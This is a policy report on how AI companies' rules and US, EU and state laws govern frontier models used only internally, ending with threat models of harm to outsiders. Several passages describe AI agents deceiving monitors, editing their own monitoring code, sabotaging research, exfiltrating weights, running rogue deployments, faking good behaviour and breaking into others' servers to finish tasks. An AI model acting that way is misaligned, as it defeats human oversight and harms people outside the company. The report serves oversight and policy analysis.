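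Crossing this threshold has limited consequences, however. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that their AI won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Such an argument would probably rest on restricting the AI, monitoring it, reviewing its code, and showing evidence that it doesn't tend to deceive. For its own models, Anthropic plans to write a Risk Report describing their capabilities and behaviour, its monitoring and the overall risk. It also expects to meet the standard it recommends for the industry, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Its plan for this threshold doesn't require staff to wait for a review before they use a new model.

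The policy also sets a threshold for automated research. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the rate of progress in AI capabilities doubles for reasons that probably include automation. In Anthropic's example, developers normally gain a factor of 3 from more computing power and another factor of 3 from better algorithms over a given period, so effective scale grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such periods into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

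METR's November estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up is close to this threshold but doesn't establish whether Anthropic has crossed it, because the estimate has a wide range and covers only well-specified tasks. Anthropic's definition compares progress in capabilities generally with the fastest sustained progress before AI contributed much. Anthropic itself decides whether it has crossed the threshold. If it finds that it has, its plans include logging all critical AI development, assessing alignment systematically and getting an external review of the resulting Risk Report.

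Risk Reports are the main replacement for the old promises. In each report, which it publishes with redactions, Anthropic gives its reasoning on whether the benefits of training or deploying its models justify the risks. Anthropic's version history (2026) shows some strengthening since February. In April, the company let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from management that appoints some of the company's directors, request outside reviews of the reports and approve the reviewers. A staff policy updated in March expanded the channels for reporting violations.

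The old thresholds had also become hard to apply. On 10 February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold that would have required a formal case on misalignment risks. It admitted that ruling this out confidently was getting harder and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like. It had already committed to writing sabotage risk reports for more capable models anyway, a sensible response to that uncertainty. The rewritten policy replaced the old system two weeks after the Opus 4.6 conclusion.

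The rewrite took effect on the same day that the first early version of Claude Mythos Preview went into internal use, following a 24-hour review. There is no evidence that one event caused the other. The company adopted the review voluntarily, but staff did have to wait to use the model until research leadership lifted the block.

thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that the rewrite broke promises on which many people had relied when making important decisions, and that the new policy is built around flexibility. Anthropic's collective action argument is a serious answer on the subject of long pauses. It is much less convincing as a reason to avoid a firm commitment on pre-access reviews. A review that takes a day costs almost nothing against competitors, so Anthropic could bind itself to one without waiting for the rest of the industry.

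### The rules compared

The table sets the two companies' current rules beside OpenAI's 2025 text.

| Question | OpenAI, 2025 framework | OpenAI, November 2026 process | Anthropic, policy version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover internal use? | Yes, for significant agents | Yes, as a separate stage | Yes, including heavy use inside AI companies |
| What triggers it? | A substantial advance that might reach a new capability threshold | Moving from sandboxed research to practical work | Reliance, access and some capacity for deception; or automated research |
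| Is there a check before staff get access? | Evaluations, yes; safeguards depend on capability and scale | Yes, a safety review | None in its plan for misaligned AI; a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview in practice |
| Who decides? | Chief executive or delegate; a board committee can reverse | OpenAI, with possible review by its advisory group and board committee | Anthropic; its trust approves outside reviewers of Risk Reports |
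| What does the company publish? | Results for major deployments, with possible redactions | An outline of the process | Risk Reports, with redactions |

Other developers' 2025 policies also covered some internal use. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended the safety case reviews in its Frontier Safety Framework to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach its thresholds for machine learning research. Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, limited access to high-risk models to a core research team and access to critical-risk models to a small number of experts. Both policies depended on how the company rated the model, so a mistakenly low rating would remove the protection.

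A broader comparison, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores are useful for comparing written commitments, but checking whether a company followed them requires access to its internal records.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. On 12 September, Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

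*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published nine days later by the AI governance research group GovAI, explains why this could matter. Outside testers have mostly examined models through external interfaces shortly before release, but many of the risks depend on how a developer uses and controls models internally. GovAI recommends that embedded evaluators cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. It also recommends continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear way to escalate serious concerns.

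On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

| Evaluator | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may redact confidential information |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first; a wider study of monitoring awaits agreement on scope |
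| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment bears most directly on internal use. It will test the claims that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests don't elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI can't demand a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions. But Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its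 conclusions.

These are valuable studies by credible groups, but the groups did not have employee-level access. thezvi points out that the evaluators have no access to Slack and can speak only to some staff, and that none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher, recalled seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary, given Altman's public promise, and got no good answer. OpenAI had recently dismissed him and two colleagues, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration. His dismissal gives him a personal stake, but the published terms support his point about access.

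Of the items on GovAI's list, the agreements cover alignment best and monitoring only partly. As described, none of them focuses on which permissions internal agents hold. An evaluator could find that a model behaves well in tests without knowing that the company had allowed it to change its own monitoring code.

Anthropic's pledge is harder to assess because less about its terms is public. METR's November study shows that outsiders can get deep access when Anthropic agrees to it, but its redactions show that the public may still have little to check. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a follow-up essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, deals partly with legislation and sets out five elements that an effective law would need at minimum.

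### How much the companies' own gates can hold back

OpenAI has lost time and money by following these rules, which is the best evidence that they affect what it does. In July, OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn staff access to a long-running model, built new safeguards and then restored limited access. The two-week training pause followed in August. IT之家 reports that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a containment failure on 20 September.

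But all three stops came after trouble had already appeared, so they show only that OpenAI can stop after a warning. A refusal at the review before staff first get access would be better evidence that the review works, but outsiders would hear of one only if the company chose to tell them. If the review has never refused access, outsiders can't tell whether it is working perfectly or approving everything.

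Developers can revise their own rules to make them stricter or weaker. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026, and some of the changes gave outsiders more power. OpenAI's revisions since August have mostly added checks. But a developer can weaken a rule just when it would start to constrain them, and competition gives it a reason to. OpenAI's 2025 framework explicitly allows it to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also say publicly what it is doing and stay more protective than its rival. These conditions are better than weakening safeguards without telling anyone, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

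Independent overseers within a company help only if they use their authority. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, writes that the board's safety committee supposedly has an effective right of approval over the company's actions, including the power to halt a model's release. The group regards the events of July as the committee's most significant test so far. The committee could presumably stop an internal deployment too, but to do so in time it would have to hear about the model before staff were relying on it.

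By November 2026, OpenAI at least had a check that models must pass before internal use, though the company designs the check, judges the results and can change the threshold for passing. OpenAI doesn't argue that this is enough. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026), its head of global affairs called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. Britain's AI Security Institute has not gone that far. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, October 2026) warned that risks now emerge during development and that progress has outpaced several practices for managing them, but the institute offered to help develop technical standards and said it was not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

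## What the law requires for models used only internally

Many legal duties begin with an event such as a release, so they may never apply to a model that stays inside the company. By late 2026, the European Union and three US states had laws that covered at least some internal use. These laws mostly require companies to keep records and file reports, and none requires a company to get safety approval before it starts using a new model.

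### How one word can decide whether a duty applies

If a company finishes a model on Monday and gives it to its own engineers on Tuesday, it hasn't deployed the model under California law, which defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. Under EU law, it hasn't placed the model on the market in the ordinary sense, since no customer can get it, but it may have put an AI system into service, which includes supplying one for its own use. A duty triggered by "internal use" would apply from Tuesday, or from Monday if testing counts as use.

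Under California law, a company that lends a model to outside testers has not deployed it, because the definition of deployment excludes access that is mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

Kwon and Casper trace the pattern to product safety law, which assumes that a company develops a product before selling it and that the danger begins with the sale. That assumption works for a car, which can't hit anyone on the road while it is still in the factory, but an AI agent with internet access can reach other people's computers while it is still used only inside the company.

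### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act treats AI models separately from the AI systems built with them. Duties for a system can begin when a developer puts it into service, which under Article 3(11) includes supplying it "for own use". Duties for a general-purpose model, one that can do a wide range of tasks, begin only when the developer places it on the market. A model that stays inside the company therefore appears to be exempt, even if a coding tool built on it is not.

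Under Recital 97, part of the explanatory text at the front of the Act, a model counts as placed on the market if its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Kwon and Casper argue that this would cover most models in internal use, because a model can't do much work until the company connects it to tools and infrastructure.

Under the same recital, however, the duties for models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. An agent that books meeting rooms would qualify for this exception, but one that writes code for a product on sale, as Claude does at Anthropic, probably wouldn't. Agents that only run experiments for a future model are harder to classify, since no customer depends on those experiments yet. Recitals guide the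 interpretation of a law without creating duties of their own, so a developer could contest either the recital's general rule or its exception.

Article 2 also contains two research exemptions. Article 2(6) covers systems that a developer builds and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this fits a model built for safety experiments but not an agent that speeds up work on commercial models. They rely on a legal analysis by Matteo Pistillo, who co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*. Article 2(8) covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market or into service. It would cover work on an unfinished successor, but it shouldn't cover the agent doing that work, because that agent is already in service.

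This reading is plausible, but Kwon and Casper acknowledge that the key boundaries are untested. It also depends on location, since they describe systems that a company deploys internally in the EU. A developer whose agents run only in California, for staff there, could argue that it has put nothing into service in the EU.

The July 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers that sign it a way to show they comply with the duties for models. As Delaney and colleagues point out, its definition of "use" includes use by the signatory itself, and the code lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. Signatories must guard against insider threats, including a model that copies itself out of the company or sabotages the company's work. They must also tell the European AI Office how they have used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models,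 which comes close to describing internal deployment.

That description belongs in a Model Report, a detailed document that a signatory must provide when it places a model on the market. For a model that stays internal, Kwon and Casper expect the AI Office to receive mainly the company's Safety and Security Framework, a high-level account of its procedures. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because if internal use counts as placing the model on the market, the developer should have to provide the Model Report as well. Delaney and colleagues list the Code as a legal basis for reports on internal use but say it applies less clearly than the US state laws do. Until the AI Office or a court settles the question, a developer has a reasonable argument for sending only the framework.

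### California: summaries, deadlines and whistleblowers

California enacted SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a transparency report with safety assessments when it deploys a new model, but not for a model it uses only internally. The enacted text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers internal use separately.

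First, a large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework has to describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and how it manages risks from internal use, including a model getting around oversight. The law sets no minimum standard for these procedures, but a company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, so promises that used to be voluntary become enforceable once they are in the framework. The company can still weaken those promises if it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

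Second, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months by default or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies in writing. Because of the word "any", the summary has to cover only the assessments that the company has made. The duty to make one comes mainly from the company's own framework, so a vague framework could lead to thin summaries.

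Third, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it, and the reporting form must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Few incidents would meet the definition. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single event. Suppose an internal agent breaks into another company and causes $20 million of damage without injuring anyone. The damage is far below the $1 billion threshold, and the categories covering stolen model weights and loss of control require a death or injury. The break-in would be reportable only under the remaining category, which covers a model that deceives its developer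 to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer makes the first judgement about whether the incident fits that description.

Legislators added some of these limits late, according to a California State Assembly analysis of the bill. They restricted certain categories of incident to those that cause harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

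Those protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or their own managers about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who makes a report. If an employee shows in court that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

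This protection is strong but covers a small group. It may not cover an engineer on a product team who notices an agent deleting its logs, although California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report violations. Such employees matter a great deal when a model is used only internally, because no customer or outside researcher could notice the same thing.

### New York's amended RAISE Act

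New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to amend it. She had objected that the original bill was not specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

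The amended text, New York State Senate (2026) bill 8828, copies most of California's law, including the definition of "deploy" and the framework's provisions on internal use. The differences mostly favour the regulator:

- A developer that wants to send internal-use summaries less often than every three months needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services. In California it only has to notify the state.
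- The deadline for reporting critical safety incidents is 72 hours, and it starts when the developer has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one has occurred.
- The office can pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies. California's equivalent power covers incident reports and whistleblower reports but doesn't mention the summaries.
- A second or later violation can cost up to $3 million.
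- The office can make rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so it could ask for more detail about internal use without a new statute.

The Act itself has no whistleblower section, which is its main weakness compared with California's law. It also covers only models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.

*N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as reproduced by Public.Law, forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement on file. "Develop" and "operate" both include internal work, so a company must have filed the statement before it uses a model internally. This requirement is much weaker than it looks, because the statement identifies the company, its offices, its main owners and its contacts but doesn't have to mention any particular model. The penalty for failing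 to file is $1,000 a day, plus any unpaid share of the state office's costs.

Two New York State Senate bills would go further. One, introduced on 15 May 2026, would set minimum standards for developers' frameworks, and the other would bring in third-party verifiers.

### Illinois and the compulsory audit

Illinois' SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, became law on 6 July 2026. Its main innovation, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), is an annual audit of a developer's compliance by an independent third party, which no other state had required. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties for large developers begin a year later.

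The audit should cover internal use. The engrossed Illinois bill, an earlier version than the final act, requires a framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) includes the same subject in its summary. LegiScan also lists rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results. An auditor could therefore check whether a company had kept a promise to review new models before extensive internal use, though a company that had promised very little could pass easily.

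The table compares the three laws. Its Illinois entries are based on Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* for the reporting rules, Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* for the whistleblower rules, and a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier, for the penalties.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the developer specifies | Every three months, or another schedule the state agrees to | Every three months, or another schedule the state agrees to |
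| Critical safety incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Company must file a disclosure statement | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year; duty begins in 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

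Davis Wright Tremaine regards the three laws as a de facto national standard because developers operate across the country, while Levi and colleagues call them part of a patchwork. For internal use, "national standard" is more accurate, since a company could use one framework, one quarterly summary and the 72-hour deadline for all three states.

### The federal bill and the White House accord

On the day California enacted SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S.2938). It would create an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy to look for dangers such as scheming and loss of control. Developers of advanced AI would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, which is deeper access than any state law gives a regulator.

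Kwon and Casper explain that the bill's weakness is again its trigger word, deployment. Every covered developer must take part, even one that never releases anything, but the ban that backs up this obligation applies only to deployment, which means release or access "outside the custody of the developer". A company that didn't release a model could therefore ignore a request about it and keep using it internally. When Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026, the bill had gone to the Senate Commerce Committee and created no duties for anyone.

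The White House has since chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed an accord on what it calls superintelligence. The accord, described in the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. All three could bear on internal use, but nobody can enforce the accord in court. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and Gizmodo reported that on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". A federal statute could tighten or loosen the requirements much more, because SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

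### Three gaps, checked against the current texts

Kwon and Casper wrote before New York had finished amending its law and before Illinois had one. They found three gaps: the scope is unclear, compliance is checked at fixed points even though the systems change continuously, and regulators lack information. The first two gaps are still largely open, and the third has narrowed a little.

**Unclear scope.** Kwon and Casper criticise California and New York for leaving "extensively" undefined. A company could claim that running two hundred agents in a month-long trial isn't extensive use, and the final New York text doesn't resolve the question. But the word appears only in the rule about reviewing safeguards before deciding to deploy a model or use it extensively. The duties to manage risks from internal use and to send summaries don't depend on how extensive the use is, so the ambiguity exempts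 developers from less than Kwon and Casper suggest. The EU's scope problem is more serious because it could exempt a model from the duties altogether.

One possible remedy is to base legal duties on whether the company relies on a system's work, whether the system can reach sensitive infrastructure, and whether it runs with reduced safeguards. These criteria fit the danger well, but regulators would have to trust the company's own description. A limit on the total computing power used to run a model would be easier to check, though it would treat a million harmless spelling corrections much like a few dangerous changes to training code.

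Compliance checks at fixed points can miss changes made between them. In Kwon and Casper's example, a company assesses a system in January, then retrains it daily and connects it to new tools throughout February. Each change is minor, but by March it may be a substantially different system. No state requires a new report just because an agent has gained permissions. New York's control over the reporting schedule makes long delays harder but doesn't solve this problem, and the Illinois audit is even less frequent, at once a year.

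The EU Code is better designed here because it ties reassessment to events, such as a model getting more tools or more computing power while it runs. But the developer decides whether a change has materially undermined its earlier safety argument, so it could add twenty tools one at a time and never find that any single addition had done so.

A regulator has to know that an internal model exists before it can ask about it. New York and Illinois now make large developers identify themselves, but neither they nor California requires a list of the models in internal use or the permissions their agents hold. Regulators in California and New York also receive summaries without the underlying test results, and the law gives them no independent way to check those summaries. The Illinois audit, which starts in 2028, will be the first legal check of this kind.

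Regulators in other industries supervise companies more closely. Kwon and Casper note that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants, and that companies must submit drug trial protocols before testing on people. They also suggest barring a company from releasing models until it complies with the rules for internal use. This would give regulators leverage over developers that want to sell their models, but not over a company that plans to keep them all internal.

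### Four months of internal use and no release

Suppose a large developer with offices in California and New York starts using a new model on 1 February 2027. Thousands of agents use it to write code and run experiments until 31 May, when the company replaces it. Nobody outside the company gets access. The company reports at the end of each calendar quarter.

| Date | What the company must do | Who hears about it |
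|---|---|---|
| Before 1 February | Keep its disclosure statement current | New York, which learns about the company but not the model |
| Before 1 February | Follow its own framework when deciding on extensive internal use | Nobody, unless it changes the framework |
| 31 March | Send a summary of any assessment of internal-use risk | California and New York, in confidence |
| 31 May | Nothing; the company retires the model | Nobody |
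| 30 June | Send the next summary | California and New York, in confidence |

The states would first learn of the model after 58 days, and only if the company had assessed its risks and named it in the required summary. The law requires a summary about the company's frontier models in general, so the company could discuss them together. If the company had set a six-month schedule in California, and the state had accepted that as reasonable, the model's internal-only use would have begun and ended before the first summary arrived.

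Suppose that on 1 April the company establishes that an agent has been deceiving its monitoring system in a way that meets the definition of a critical safety incident. The company must report the incident to New York by 4 April and to California by 16 April. If it decides instead that the deception didn't materially increase catastrophic risk, it doesn't have to tell either state.

The public would learn almost nothing, because the summaries and incident reports are exempt from public records laws. California's annual report on incidents, due from January 2027, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, and New York's begins a year later. Having an office in Illinois wouldn't subject the developer to an audit yet, because that duty starts in 2028.

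Neither California's law nor New York's lets a regulator forbid internal use on safety grounds. The attorney general of either state could seek a penalty if the company broke its own framework or sent no summary. New York could also fine a developer that had failed to file its disclosure statement, but the fine would total $120,000 over the whole 120 days, for a company with revenue of at least $500 million.

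The EU comes closest to having the power to stop internal use. Article 93 of the AI Act lets the European Commission request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Those remedies suit a product that customers already have. To use them on a model used only internally, the Commission would first have to establish that the company had put the model into service in the EU, that the model therefore counted as on the market under Recital 97, and that the exception for purely internal processes didn't apply. The Commission would also have to find out about the model within four months.

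### What the reports should contain

Since the laws leave the content of internal-use summaries largely to developers, two groups of researchers proposed more detailed standards in April 2026. Delaney and colleagues, at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, wrote a guide to risk reports that would suit California, New York and the EU together. They concentrate on two dangers: an AI system that misbehaves on its own initiative, and an employee or contractor who misuses or steals a model. For each, the developer should answer three questions:

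1. **Means:** could the model or the person cause serious harm, and do so covertly? Evidence includes test scores, the share of the company's real engineering tasks that the model can complete, and how much of its reasoning people can read.
2. **Motive:** is there any inclination to cause harm? For a model, the evidence includes staged temptations and logs of misbehaviour in ordinary use.
3. **Opportunity:** would permissions, access controls and monitoring let the harm happen unnoticed?

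A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks the means, opportunity or motive to cause harm. The argument from lack of opportunity holds only as long as the company keeps testing its controls by attacking them. Delaney and colleagues expect the argument from lack of means to weaken as models improve, and they think developers will eventually rely mostly on lack of motive. Motive is also the hardest of the three to measure, because models sometimes fake good behaviour.

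The guide recommends earlier reporting than the law requires. It covers a system that poses more risk than anything the developer has released. If a change significantly invalidates the previous safety argument, the developer should send the regulator a comprehensive update within 14 days. Quarterly reports then account for small changes that add up. In the four-month example, regulators in New York and California would learn about the model by mid-February instead of the end of March, and would also receive an argument that its use was acceptably safe.

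Delaney and colleagues also want each report to include the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion, which would make it much harder to write a reassuring summary. Details of the defences against insiders would go to regulators in a confidential annex, since they could help a thief. The guide leaves out harm from incompetence, such as faulty code that an agent writes because the task is too hard for it. This exclusion is hard to accept, because an agent with execute permissions can do a lot of damage that way, and a regulator would want to know about the damage whatever its cause.

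Charnock and colleagues, in a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, ask what facts a developer should disclose and sort them into four categories:

| Category | Examples of what a developer would disclose |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on tests of AI research; how far internal models outperform public ones; the share of computing power that goes to internal models |
| Usage | The tasks agents do; whether they run unsteered for seconds, minutes, hours or days; the share of changes to training code that a human expert reviews |
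| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and controls; attempts to fool the monitors; results of misalignment tests |
| Governance | Prohibited uses; who has access; how the company responds to worrying behaviour |

Under the proposal, developers would report after any significant change in internal use, and at least every 90 days. The report should include any new use of a model for privileged work, even if the developer thinks its existing safety argument covers that use. Sensitive details could go only to regulators or trusted evaluators, with a shorter version for the public.

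Charnock and colleagues recognise that full disclosure would burden companies, so they start with four items: the behaviours a company watches for and its planned responses, how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models, the safeguards in place, and the share of changes to training code that an expert reviews. These are sensible choices for keeping the burden low, but they leave out how long agents run without human steering. The paper also gives low priority to the number of internal deployments and how long each has been running. A company could therefore disclose all four items without revealing that thousands of agents had been working on one model for four months.

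Neither proposal provides a way to check what a company writes. Charnock and colleagues think that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, and SB 53 penalises materially false statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. But a company can also be honestly mistaken. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which Anthropic could not have reported beforehand because it didn't know about them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have since voluntarily let METR examine their most capable internal models for the first cross-company assessment of the risks from internal deployment.

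## How internal use could harm people outside the company

Most laws and company policies put their main checks at release, which suits products that become dangerous only when people start using them. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, published in January 2025, argues that powerful AI is different. Testing cars, toys and medicines before sale is early enough because the main danger is to the user. METR accepts that testing before release also prevents a lot of AI harm, such as criminals misusing a public model, and doesn't want developers to drop it. But a model that can automate AI research or help build a biological weapon also endangers people who never use it. METR compares such models to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, for which society requires strong security long before deployment.

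The danger can start before staff use the model. METR points out that a trained model can be stolen for as long as the company stores it, whereas the company can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use. That last point is a little too optimistic, because switching off an agent doesn't undo any damage it has already done, such as changing the training code or breaking into someone's server.

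Internal use could harm people outside the company in four main ways. For each, the table lists the permission that matters most and what a later check before public release could still do.

| Pathway | Permission that matters most | What a later release gate could do |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of the model | Reading the stored weights | Nothing about a copy that thieves already have |
| Misuse by an insider | Using a version without refusals or filters | Reveal what the insider could have done, but too late to prevent it |
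| Misaligned action by an agent | Running code with access to the internet or to training systems | Keep a faulty model from customers, but not reverse what it did inside the company |
| Power through a hidden lead | Deciding who may instruct the agents and how much computing power they get | Nothing if the company never plans a release |

Strict requirements for public release could make two of these cases worse by keeping a model internal for longer. During that time, the company keeps its lead over everyone else, and thieves have more reason to steal the model because they can't buy access to it.

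### Theft of the model

To steal and use an internal model, a thief has to reach its stored weights, copy them out of the company without being stopped, and have the hardware and skill to run them. The thief can then run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can try to train away its refusals. Acharya and Delaney argue that internal models are a prime target for nation states because they may be well ahead of public models in hacking, biotechnology and AI research. They also think the industry's current security is probably too weak to stop such attackers.

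Copying the weights is probably the hardest step. They are stored in a very large file, so a company can limit how much data leaves the machines that hold it and investigate unusual traffic. Research methods are much easier to take, because an employee could remember an important one. METR warns that thieves could use these secrets to build their own model. Permission to read the codebase is therefore more sensitive than it looks, for agents as well as people.

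METR acknowledges that secrecy gives some protection, since thieves are less likely to target a model they haven't heard of. But any competent spy agency would by now assume that frontier developers have better models than the ones they sell.

Developers have a strong motive to prevent theft of their model weights because the weights are valuable to them, but they would bear only part of the cost of a theft. Suppose a theft would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $10 billion. A security measure that cuts the chance of theft by one percentage point is worth $10 million to the developer and $110 million to society. If the measure costs $50 million, a developer that considers only its own losses won't pay for it.

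### Misuse by insiders

The British defence think tank RUSI defines an insider as someone who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. To harm outsiders with an internal model, an insider needs a motive, a way past the company's monitoring, and a version of the model that will help, most obviously a helpful-only one. The model must also provide something the insider couldn't easily get elsewhere.

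A company has far fewer employees than public users, and it knows who the employees are. If 5,000 employees can use an internal model and 100 million people can use the public one, the average employee would have to be 20,000 times as dangerous as the average customer for the two groups to pose the same total risk. This is a good reason to worry mainly about customers when the threat is fraud or petty hacking, but a weaker one when the threat is catastrophic misuse. If refusals and filters stop almost every customer from getting help with a biological weapon, and nothing stops an employee with a helpful-only model, the employee could plausibly be 20,000 times as dangerous.

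Contractors sometimes have access too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons did not cover contractors' chats for eleven months, until April 2026. Most of those chats were presumably routine work, but they lacked a safeguard that applied to customers, even though Anthropic probably knew the contractors less well than its own staff.

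How far an insider could get depends on the kind of harm. An insider who wants to make a biological weapon still needs materials, a laboratory and practical skill, and the authorities may notice the attempt to get them. One who wants to hack other people's computers needs little more than the model and an internet connection, and the hardest part is probably avoiding the company's monitoring.

### Misaligned action by an agent

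RUSI's *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* points out that the definition of an insider still applies if the insider is an AI system. In one of the two threat scenarios that Stix and colleagues describe, the insider is a misaligned system that a company uses for its own AI research and development. People lose control as the system gains influence over later models.

To cause harm in this way, an agent must be inclined to do something its developers don't want, have the permissions to do it, and get past the monitoring. It could then run unauthorised copies of itself on company servers, copy its own weights out of the company, or corrupt the development of later models. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) gives another example, an agent that plants malware in the systems developers use to build AI. An agent could harm outsiders most directly by attacking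 their computers over the internet, as agents did in 2026.

An agent can harm people outside the company without having any hidden goal. If it has a difficult task and finds that the answer is on someone else's server, it may break in just to finish the task. A scheming agent would be more dangerous because it would also try to avoid attention and might wait for a better opportunity.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, meaning a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents lacked the means to make such a deployment highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring, but METR expected that within months they would get substantially better at keeping one running. The companies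 could redact non-public information and withdraw silently from the exercise, though METR disclosed both conditions and did not need the companies' approval to publish.

Developers also have their own reasons to prevent sabotage, because an agent that ruins experiments wastes their time and money. This incentive is strongest when the company itself is harmed. An agent that breaks into another organisation's server to complete its task may seem productive to its developer until somebody complains. Stix and colleagues argue more generally that companies have weaker incentives to build safeguards for internal use than for products that customers will see.

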